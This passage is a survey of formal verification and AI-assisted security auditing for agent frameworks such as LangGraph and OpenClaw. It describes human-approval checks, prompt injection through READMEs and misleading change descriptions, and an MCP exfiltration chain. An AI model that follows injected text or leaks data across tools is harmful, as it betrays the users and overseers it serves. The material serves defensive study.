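A model written by hand takes time and can contain its own mistakes. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step by extracting a graph from programs written with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's ADK. The paper compares this approach with SPIN, a general model checker that needs a description in its own language. An email workflow with eight nodes took about 60 lines to describe for SPIN, while Agentproof extracts the graph with one function call.

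LangGraph programs already define a graph, but the other frameworks need more interpretation. Agentproof turns CrewAI's list of tasks into a sequence, works out which AutoGen agent can speak after which, and flattens ADK's nested agents. It labels each node by type, such as a model call, a tool or a human step, and then runs six structural checks:

- The workflow can reach every exit.
- Every step that the workflow can reach has a route to an exit.
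- No step other than an exit is a dead end.
- Every route out of a branching step has a condition.
- The workflow contains a human step.
- Every tool step names its tools.

The fifth check has a stricter, optional form for sensitive tools. Agentproof removes every human step from the graph and tests whether the workflow can still reach the tool. If it can, some route avoids human review. In the email workflow, this would catch a direct link from draft to send but miss the timeout, because the timeout route passes through the review step and the graph doesn't record whether the reviewer approved.

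Agentproof is also unreliable at recognizing human steps in LangGraph, because it mainly looks for "human" in the step's name. It would mistake a step called `manager_review` for a model call, and might mistake `human_readable_summary` for a human review. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's own markers for pausing a run instead.

Agentproof has a small policy language, based on part of linear temporal logic, for rules about the order of events. A rule can forbid an event, require one event to follow another (optionally within a set number of steps), or require a condition to hold until an event occurs, and rules can be combined. Agentproof turns each rule into a small state machine. It then explores every combination of workflow position and machine state, and reports any path that breaks the rule.

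All 15 policies that Xavier and colleagues tried fit this language, but they wrote both the policies and the language, as they acknowledge. One policy also shows how easily a formula can miss its purpose. They wrote "Deploy approval" as:

`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

This requires an approval after a deployment, when the software is already live. Under the paper's definition, the monitor reports a violation only if a second deployment begins before any approval, so a single unapproved deployment would pass. An auditor would want the rule "no deployment until approval", but the language can't express it directly because a rule that uses "until" can't contain "not". The stricter human-step check comes closer.

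### What Agentproof found

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, six for LangGraph and four for each of the other frameworks. Each workflow had 5 to 12 nodes, and some included deliberate mistakes.

| Defect | Workflows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | A drafted email never reaches the send step |
| Exit that the workflow can't reach | 1 | Brainstorming agents take turns forever |
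| Branch without a condition | 1 | A debate moderator |
| Tool step that names no tool | 1 | A data cleaner |
| No human step | 10 | Onboarding without approval |

Five of the 18 workflows had a structural defect, and ten had no human step. A missing human step isn't always a fault, since a low-risk task may not need one. The paper reports one false positive and a precision of 75% for this check, which implies that three of the ten findings were clearly correct and six were arguable.

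These results show that the checks detect the defects they target. They can't show how common such defects are, because the team put the defects in the workflows. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the results as evidence that real-world workflow patterns contain structural defects. The team also simulated ten random runs of each workflow, and the exhaustive check found a missing review that those runs had not reached.

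On an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds, fast enough for developers to run them after every change. Accuracy is a bigger concern. The team checked its extraction on 27 small test programs that imitate the frameworks, not on real projects. It also didn't measure how many false alarms come from routes in the graph that the program could never take.

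### Thirty properties and no program

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, October 2025) describes a general design instead of particular programs. Its first model covers a host agent, which takes a user's request, divides it into sub-tasks, assigns them to tools or other agents, and combines the results. The second follows one sub-task through states such as waiting for another sub-task, ready, in progress, failed and completed.

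They define 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the sub-tasks. Some are safety properties, such as the rule that a sub-task can't start until those it depends on are complete. Others are liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. The first property on their list is a liveness property:

AG (request → AF response)

This formula uses a related logic for describing the different futures a system could have. AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path", so the formula requires that every request eventually gets a response. The email workflow that passed the safety check would fail a similar requirement, because a reviewer may never answer. The timeout fixes that problem but breaks the safety property, so a developer who checked only one of the two properties could break the other.

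The 30 properties contain a similar conflict. One requires a response to every request. Another allows a response only after the host agent has started every sub-task, and a third prevents a sub-task from starting until the ones it depends on are complete. Suppose an agent must calculate the risk of an investment before buying it, and the calculation fails permanently. The purchase can then never start, so the agent can never respond, even to report the failure. No system can satisfy all three properties in this case unless the host agent can replace its plan.

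Running the properties through a model checker could have exposed this conflict, but Allegrini and colleagues do not report doing so. They leave automatic extraction of models from code to future work. They also assume that a validation module correctly identifies trustworthy tools and agents, although identifying them is one of the hardest parts of building such a system. The paper is most useful as a list of candidate requirements, but an auditor would still have to connect terms such as "validated" and "completed" to a particular program's code.

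### Why a verified model can have vulnerable code

Some facts that the code has to work out are true by definition in a formal model. In a model of message routing, for example, two senders are different people if they have different labels. OpenClaw's Telegram code identified senders by username, which they could change. A proof that the router keeps different senders apart could be correct and still give no protection against someone who had taken a permitted username.

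OpenClaw's command checks had a similar flaw, in which a program accepted shortened option names that the checker didn't recognize. A formal model might record only whether a command is permitted and leave out the code that decides this. Such a model would show that forbidden commands never run, so it would miss this flaw. OpenClaw's own model may be more detailed.

The property can also be too weak. Suppose a reviewer approves an email and the agent then rewrites it before sending. The formula G (send → approved) still holds, although nobody has read the final version. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that would prevent this by linking a user's confirmation to the exact proposed call and the current state of the relevant data. The guard accepts each confirmation only once. A model's claim that the customer has already agreed isn't enough, because the guard checks its own record of the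 confirmation.

Researchers can compare a model with the code in either direction. In one direction, they record runs of the program and check whether the model allows them. *Specula* (2026) explains that a recorded run the model doesn't allow shows where the model and the code differ. Even if the model allows every recorded run, the two may still differ on runs that nobody recorded.

The other way is to find a counterexample in the model and try it on the real software. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for five agent protocols, including MCP. Its system, AgentThread, uses a language model to help turn the protocols' documents into structured records, converts the records into TLA+, and replays counterexamples against the official software libraries where possible. It distinguishes four explanations for a failure: the specification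 may permit unsafe behaviour, its wording may be ambiguous, the model may contain a mistake, or the library may break a clearly stated rule in the specification.

Zheng and colleagues report 35 findings about the specifications, supported by 80 tests of real implementations, and another 30 failures that appear only when protocols work together. They count a failure as a violation only if a specification says implementers "must" do the thing that was not done. They classify the rest as missed recommendations or as protections that the specification never mentions. In one example, an agent reads a web page through one MCP server and a local file through another, then sends the file's contents out through the first server. Each server can work correctly, and no protocol makes anyone responsible for preventing this combination.

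Despite these gaps, a verified model rules out errors in the design. If the code follows the model and the assumptions hold, no order of events within the explored bounds can break the property. Ordinary testing can't give that assurance, especially for errors such as the pairing race, which appear only when two events happen at almost the same time.

An auditor can also use the model to decide what to check in the code. To find out whether an email could ever go out unapproved, the auditor can ask whether every call to the mail service goes through the send step, whether anything except the reviewer's decision can set `approved`, and whether the approval applies to the final text. A scanner or a human reviewer can check each of these with the methods in earlier sections.

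### Proofs about code that runs

Another way to address the gap is to prove properties of the running code itself. Several projects in 2026 used Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, but some of their proofs are still about a model rather than the running code. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what Lean verifies from the assumptions needed to apply the result to a deployed system. *PerMIT* (2026), which concerns agents' long-term memory, also notes that Lean doesn't verify that the paper's model matches a deployed runtime.

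*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) closes more of this gap with a new agent runtime, written in Lean at Amazon. The program won't compile if a change breaks a proved property. When an agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each of the agent's permissions, such as access to one folder or a list of websites. Operations that affect files, processes or the network require the matching token, so there is no way to write the call in a tool that lacks it.

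One theorem states that a file tool can't specify a path outside its permitted folders. The theorem covers only the text of the path, so the runtime needs a separate check for symbolic links, which can lead outside a folder even when the path's text doesn't show it.

Another theorem resembles the rule in the email workflow. Under the default settings, a tool always goes through review if its effects are irreversible and no token limits its reach. But the reviewer is normally another language model. A person decides only if the reviewer and the agent still disagree after a short exchange, so an irreversible action can go ahead without human approval. A web request to a permitted site needs no review, because someone approved the site when setting up the token.

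Eisenach and colleagues prove theorems about individual checks, but they argue only informally that the checks work together and have no theorem that a whole session is safe. They also have to trust Lean, six small files of C code, the Linux kernel, several outside programs and the model provider's interface. An agent misled by an attacker can still do any harm its permissions allow.

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) proves properties of a smaller component that could work alongside existing tools. A compiled Lean program checks each call against the user's permissions before Python code runs the tool. It also tracks permissions the agent has used up, which can behave in surprising ways.

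For example, suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and Agenra always uses the first permission that fits. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B, even though the developer only added permission. It can also delete A a second time, which the original rules didn't allow.

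Agenra can certify that a change to the permissions keeps every previously permitted sequence of calls working. The team tested this on 51 changes it wrote itself. Agenra certified all 21 that kept the old sequences working and none of the 30 that didn't. The certificate covers only usefulness, so an unsafe change can still be certified. For example, Agenra would certify raising a limit from one email to two, because everything that worked before still works, even if the limit was meant to prevent the second email.

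A separate analysis searches for forbidden sequences up to a chosen length. It returns the verdict "VACUOUS" if it finds neither a forbidden sequence nor a useful one. Like OpenClaw's broken models, this guards against a check that passes without proving anything.

The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies, passes calls to Lean and runs the tools. If a developer connects Agenra to an existing framework, that framework also has to stop rejected tool calls from running. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues say they have not verified the complete integration.

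None of these proofs covers the runtime code of LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, OpenClaw or any other widely used framework, and nobody seems to have published one that does. L3M is a new system, and Agenra verifies a component that sits in front of the tools.

However, proofs about large programs are becoming more feasible. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a team that used many Claude Code agents in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. A proof checker verifies each step of the 1.6-million-line proof, so people don't need to read most of it, but they do need to get the specifications right. An agent framework would be harder to verify than xv6 in at least one respect, because its developers change it constantly. OpenClaw's maintainers, for example, would have to update any proof to match their security fixes.

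## What language models add as auditors

Unlike an AI-written proof, a language model's vulnerability report usually cannot be checked automatically, so someone has to separate the correct reports from plausible but mistaken ones that cite real functions. Published designs therefore limit what the model decides. In some, the model only supplies facts to a conventional analyser or reviews the analyser's findings. In the most ambitious, it performs the audit in stages and a person confirms the results.

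### Supplying facts to CodeQL

*Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection* (Ghebremichael, Vasan and colleagues, 2026) describes SemTaint, which helps CodeQL analyse packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. JavaScript programs often choose which function to call only while running, which can break data-flow paths as an agent framework's indirect tool calls do. For 60% of the 2.8 million function calls in 938 packages, CodeQL couldn't determine precisely which function would run.

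SemTaint divides the work between CodeQL and three language-model agents. The first agent reads the package and proposes sources and sinks. CodeQL then finds the unresolved calls that data from a source might reach or that might lead to a sink. The second agent works out which function each call runs, and CodeQL adds these links and searches for paths as usual. If a path goes through a third-party library, the third agent reads the library's code to judge whether it makes the data safe.

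CodeQL still determines whether a path exists, and SemTaint discards any proposed fact that doesn't match a real place in the code. This also meant the model had to examine only 5,195 of the 94,909 unresolved calls in the test packages.

SemTaint helped CodeQL detect 106 (65%) of 162 known vulnerabilities that CodeQL missed on its own. The evaluation started with 957 flaws from npm advisories published up to June 2021. It excluded 290 that CodeQL could already find, 336 of types that CodeQL doesn't cover, and others for further reasons. That left 172, ten of which were used during development. The 65% therefore isn't SemTaint's recall on npm flaws in general. Adding the 106 to CodeQL's 290 gives 396 of the original 957, or 41%, up from 30%. That is still a large improvement, although GPT-5, which SemTaint relies on heavily, may have seen some of these old advisories in training.

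Better lists of sources and sinks were enough to find 81 of the 106. The other 25 required repaired call links, with or without better lists, so a tool that only improved the lists would have missed them.

Ghebremichael and colleagues didn't count false alarms on the 162. In a separate trial on ten popular packages, SemTaint raised 34 alerts. Thirteen were correct and corresponded to four distinct vulnerabilities, all previously unknown. In ten of the 21 incorrect alerts, CodeQL didn't recognize an adequate check on the path. The other 11 described intended behaviour, as in a package whose purpose is to pass its user's input to a shell. Agent frameworks have many functions like that, so SemTaint might raise more such alerts on them, but the evaluation didn't include any agent frameworks.

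### Reviewing another tool's findings

A model can also sort the alerts that an analyser produces. In TaintP2X, the model's review dismissed many false alarms but also a few real flaws. GitHub's security researchers first used the framework described in *How to scan for vulnerabilities* to triage CodeQL alerts. They later let the model audit code more freely, and they name invented findings and false positives as the main difficulty.

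Dismissing a real vulnerability may be more dangerous than raising a false alarm, which a person can still review and reject. Nobody looks at a dismissed alert again unless the project regularly checks a sample of them. Promptfoo's *LLM Agent False Negative* summarizes tests in which coding agents, including OpenHands and Aider, filtered alerts from CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube. The agents dismissed some exploitable vulnerabilities as false alarms, especially those that can't be recognized without knowing the project's own policies.

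### Audits that the model runs in stages

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent audit of named agent projects. Its system first uses ordinary code parsing to map an agent's components and the links between them. It then marks possible weaknesses and the agent's existing guards on the map. The possible weaknesses come from public reports about similar components and from a language model that reads the code using a set of security checklists. The system uses the map to find routes from outside input to a sensitive operation, and a model writes a conversation of up to five turns to test each route on the running agent. Security experts review any findings the tests confirm.

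AgentLens examined the coding agents Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It tested 70 routes and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which had CVE numbers when the paper appeared in November 2026. Each agent took about 40 minutes. On Langflow, which AgentFuzz's developers had also tested, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities and AgentFuzz found three.

Two of the 12 CVEs concern file paths that lead outside the agent's workspace, which almost anyone would consider a flaw. In at least six others, text such as a README file or a project's coding guidelines changes what the model writes or does. OpenClaw's maintainers would close many such reports as prompt injection, so the total of 44 depends partly on a broad definition of vulnerability.

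Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 known OpenClaw flaws, and it found 15. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens used, found none in one run and two in each of two others when working alone. This is good evidence that the process around the model matters more than the model's memory of old advisories. AgentLens searches public vulnerability databases, but the researchers say they excluded reports about the versions under test.

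The 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, part of a Chinese security company, audited a wider group of products. Its *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (May 2026) covers OpenClaw and ten products derived from it or modelled on it. The institute's AI agent found 23 flaws, all with numbers from China's national vulnerability database. Four were in OpenClaw and seven in Nanobot, a smaller assistant. The institute rated two of the 23 critical and ten high.

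One of the flaws in OpenClaw was that it checked that someone had approved a script, but not that the script was unchanged when it ran. The property "no script runs without approval" would have held in a simple formal model of this code, for the reason given in the previous section. The agent also found an outdated copy of OpenClaw, with a known flaw, inside another company's product. Products written from scratch repeated some of OpenClaw's mistakes, including incomplete checks for private network addresses. One of these products limited login attempts by an address that the caller could fake.

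It is unclear how much people contributed to the audit. The institute calls its agent's discovery process "fully automated", but it also mentions a team and describes the 23 flaws as confirmed, without explaining who confirmed them or how. It reported all 23 to the vendors but doesn't list which vendors agreed. It didn't publish its costs or a count of rejected findings. The audit shows that such an agent can find real flaws across many products, but without that count, readers can't estimate the agent's precision.

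*From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026), from the French security company Quarkslab, is much more explicit about the human role. It describes the company's workflow on FreeRDP, an ordinary open-source program for controlling a computer remotely. Quarkslab's software builds a searchable map of the code, and AI agents analyse selected parts, sort the possible vulnerabilities and try to reproduce them. The agents then look for flaws that can be combined. A researcher checks each important step and decides which leads deserve more time. The workflow found two vulnerabilities that together let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

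Quarkslab chose this arrangement partly because when a fully automatic tool delivers only a conclusion, the researcher has to redo the work to check it. *ESAA-Security* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) takes this concern further and proposes logging every step of an audit, covering 95 checks, so that others can replay the record. The paper presents no test results. A complete log would show how an auditor reached a false conclusion, but logging alone wouldn't prevent the error.

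Companies have also audited OpenClaw alone. In early 2026, AISLE, a security company, reported that its AI analyser had found the vulnerabilities behind 15 of the 73 advisories OpenClaw had published by then. Published advisories are stronger evidence than a company's own count of findings. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw vulnerabilities exposed by AI-powered code scanner* describes other flaws, including one that gave access to protected functions without authentication. The researchers reproduced these flaws, and OpenClaw's maintainers patched them.

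### How many raw findings survive review

Few audits of agent projects publish both their raw and confirmed findings. The largest public record that includes both is Anthropic's (2026) running count of the flaws its Claude models have found across open-source software. None of the projects named in it by 2 November 2026 is an agent framework.

By that date the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that the outside firms had not checked first, and had patched 629 of the flaws.

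The 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the candidates that the firms have reviewed, about a sixth of the 37,966. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, so a smaller share of the rest may be vulnerabilities worth fixing. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed group includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reported findings were duplicates of each other.

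Severity ratings are less reliable than the confirmations suggest. Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating 88% of the time. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' in September, and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings critical or high, while the maintainers had given those ratings to only 51.3%. The comparison covers only findings that maintainers had rated, and Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who received five findings and judged only one to be a vulnerability. Maintainers know how people use their software, which probably explains much of the gap.

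| Audit | Candidates | Confirmed | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghebremichael and colleagues, ten npm packages | 34 alerts | 4 distinct flaws | The researchers, by reproducing them |
| Lv and colleagues, five coding agents | 70 routes | 44 | Test runs, then security experts |
| 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, OpenClaw and ten other products | Not published | 23 | The institute itself |
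| Anthropic, open-source software | 37,966 | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | Outside security firms |

A candidate means something different in each row, so dividing one column by the other wouldn't give a fair ranking of the systems.

### Whether repeated runs agree

A rule-based scanner normally gives the same results each time it scans the same code. Contrast Security, a company that sells its own security tools, ran one AI scanner three times on the same codebase, and it reproduced only 17% of its findings. Three different AI scanners agreed on just 5%. Contrast estimated that the fee for using the model was the smallest cost of scanning, by a factor of 400. Contrast has an interest in these results, but IAL-Scan's filter also varied from run to run.

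Findings that don't repeat across runs may still be real. If every finding is real and each run has an independent 50% chance of catching each flaw, 12.5% of the flaws will turn up in all three runs and 87.5% in at least one. Only about 14% of the findings on the combined list would then appear every time. A scanner with perfect precision and mediocre recall might therefore produce agreement of 17%. A scanner whose findings are mostly false could equally produce it, and the only way to tell which is the case is to check the findings.

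A project can run the model several times and combine the results, which should raise recall but also gives reviewers more to read. SemTaint runs the model three times and keeps every source, sink and call link that any run proposes, because CodeQL will still test them. It takes a majority vote on whether a library makes data safe, because one wrong answer there could hide a flaw.

### Whether executable checks help

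Reproducing a flaw is the most convincing way to confirm it, and AgentLens confirmed 44 vulnerabilities from 70 routes by running the agent. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such checks help AI reviewers judge whether code changes by stronger coding agents solved the assigned problem. The changes were general bug fixes, but reviewing them shares much of the difficulty of security review because most of the defects were omissions.

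In one example, an agent had to make a function accept only true or false. Its code looked right and came with a test, but the function still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to true. A reviewer could easily miss this when reading the code, but a test that passed 1 to the function would reveal it.

Giving reviewers a summary of the evidence made them reject more changes without making them much better at telling defective changes from good ones. GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective changes in a small development set, but it also rejected 86% of the good ones. When Guo and colleagues added results from the official tests, five of six reviewers improved on both measures across 122 new cases, and two got every case right. But the same tests defined the correct answers, so reviewers only had to read the results properly.

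Real projects don't have a hidden set of correct tests, so the researchers tried a version that used automatically generated tests and error checks. They kept a generated test only if it failed on the original code. With these checks, reviewers caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the good changes. Most of the wrong rejections were in cases that the automatic checks hadn't settled. Executable checks help a great deal when they test the right thing, but such checks are hard to produce. Security has one advantage, because a harmless test value that reaches a shell command is fairly clear evidence of a flaw, but this doesn't help with authorization flaws.

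AI reviewers also read the description that comes with a code change, and an attacker could write a misleading one. Public evidence on how often this works is scarce. Guo and colleagues studied honest mistakes, and they note that a coding agent's account of its own work can be relied on only if the agent is honest. The agents' accounts revealed the omission in 19 of the 24 changes where one was planted.

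Descriptions are a risk because they could carry a prompt injection. Hiding them wouldn't be enough, since one small model that saw only the code accepted all nine changes that left out required behaviour. An auditor could at least refuse to count any description as evidence that a check exists.

### What machine-generated reports cost maintainers

Anyone can now use a model to look for vulnerabilities in a project and send the output to its maintainers. OpenClaw says it received 1,309 security reports through GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, nearly 12 a day. Maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Reports marked critical were the least reliable, with maintainers closing 95 of 109, or 87%.

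OpenClaw doesn't say how many of these reports a machine wrote. It also uses its own trust model to decide which reports are invalid, and some outside researchers would dispute that model. But many of OpenClaw's examples are weak by any standard, such as the complaint that plug-ins can run code.

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). He considered a report burdensome if it takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's unpaid time. At that rate, OpenClaw's 746 invalid reports would have taken 1,492 to 5,968 hours, or roughly nine months to three years of full-time work for one person. The true figure is probably lower, because a maintainer with a written trust model can close an obvious misunderstanding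 in minutes.

Maintainers receive these security reports on top of other machine-made work. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that some contributors had hundreds of proposed code changes open at once, and that some people copied others' proposals to build a reputation. Pi, the agent framework underneath OpenClaw, was getting 30 to 50 AI-generated issues a day, according to the newsletter MyClaw. Pi now closes new issues automatically unless the contributor has shown they can submit useful work. This saves the maintainers time, but a newcomer who finds a real vulnerability might give up if the project has no separate way to report it.

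Ordinary software has the same problem. Lair recounts that at curl, the share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5%, and the project ended its bug bounty. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), a maintainer reports handling 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all of them AI-written, and usually finding three to five duplicates. Even accurate reports can arrive too quickly. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond.

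An obvious response is to automate triage, as OpenClaw does with ClawSweeper, a tool that sorts incoming issues and code changes. But mistakes by automated tools also create work. In one month, OpenClaw's team closed around 460 appeals from skill authors whose skills its automated scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

### Continuous auditing and human confirmation

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concludes that projects should run the models themselves, as part of the automatic tests on their code. Maintainers have to do most of the triage when they don't already trust the outside researcher reporting a flaw, so sorting the security inbox takes about as much work as sorting a model's raw output. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed also protects users less than it once did, because attackers can use their own models to look for it.

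This argument applies well to agent frameworks because their code changes so quickly. A yearly audit of OpenClaw would be out of date within days. The project already runs CodeQL, Semgrep and OpenAI's Codex Security to catch weak code before it enters the codebase. When findings stay inside a project, its maintainers also avoid the letters, deadlines and CVE requests that come with an outside report.

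One argument for having a person confirm each result is that the companies with the most automation still rely on human review. Anthropic calls human triage the step that limits its disclosures, and its *Claude Security* product, which runs scheduled scans, requires the customer to approve every fix. Another argument is that more scanning won't correct the mistakes described above. SemTaint's 11 alerts about intended behaviour would come back on every run, and a model without the project's policy would dismiss the same flaw each time.

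Independence also matters, because if the same model writes the code, reviews it and writes the tests, one misunderstanding can pass through all three. A different model may help, but we can't tell from Contrast's 5% agreement whether different scanners catch each other's misses or just make different mistakes. A human reviewer brings knowledge from outside the code, but adds little if they approve findings without investigating them.

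The two proposals conflict less than the argument that human review is obsolete would suggest. A project could scan every change automatically, require each finding to be reproduced where possible, and ask a person to judge only the findings that remain. Anyone reporting a vulnerability to another project should do this work first, because otherwise a volunteer has to do it. None of these audits compared the approaches on the same framework, so it is unknown how much this arrangement would save over either extreme.

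Continuous auditing also requires rechecking the auditor. In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider can replace a model without changing its name, so last month's test results may describe a different auditor. Their system discards old test evidence when the model changes, and recalculates its verdict in about a millisecond when the project's policy changes. They measured only that speed, not whether the auditor finds flaws. To test that, a framework's maintainers could rerun the auditor on their own past vulnerabilities after each model change, preferably unpublished ones, since a newer model may have been trained on the published advisories.
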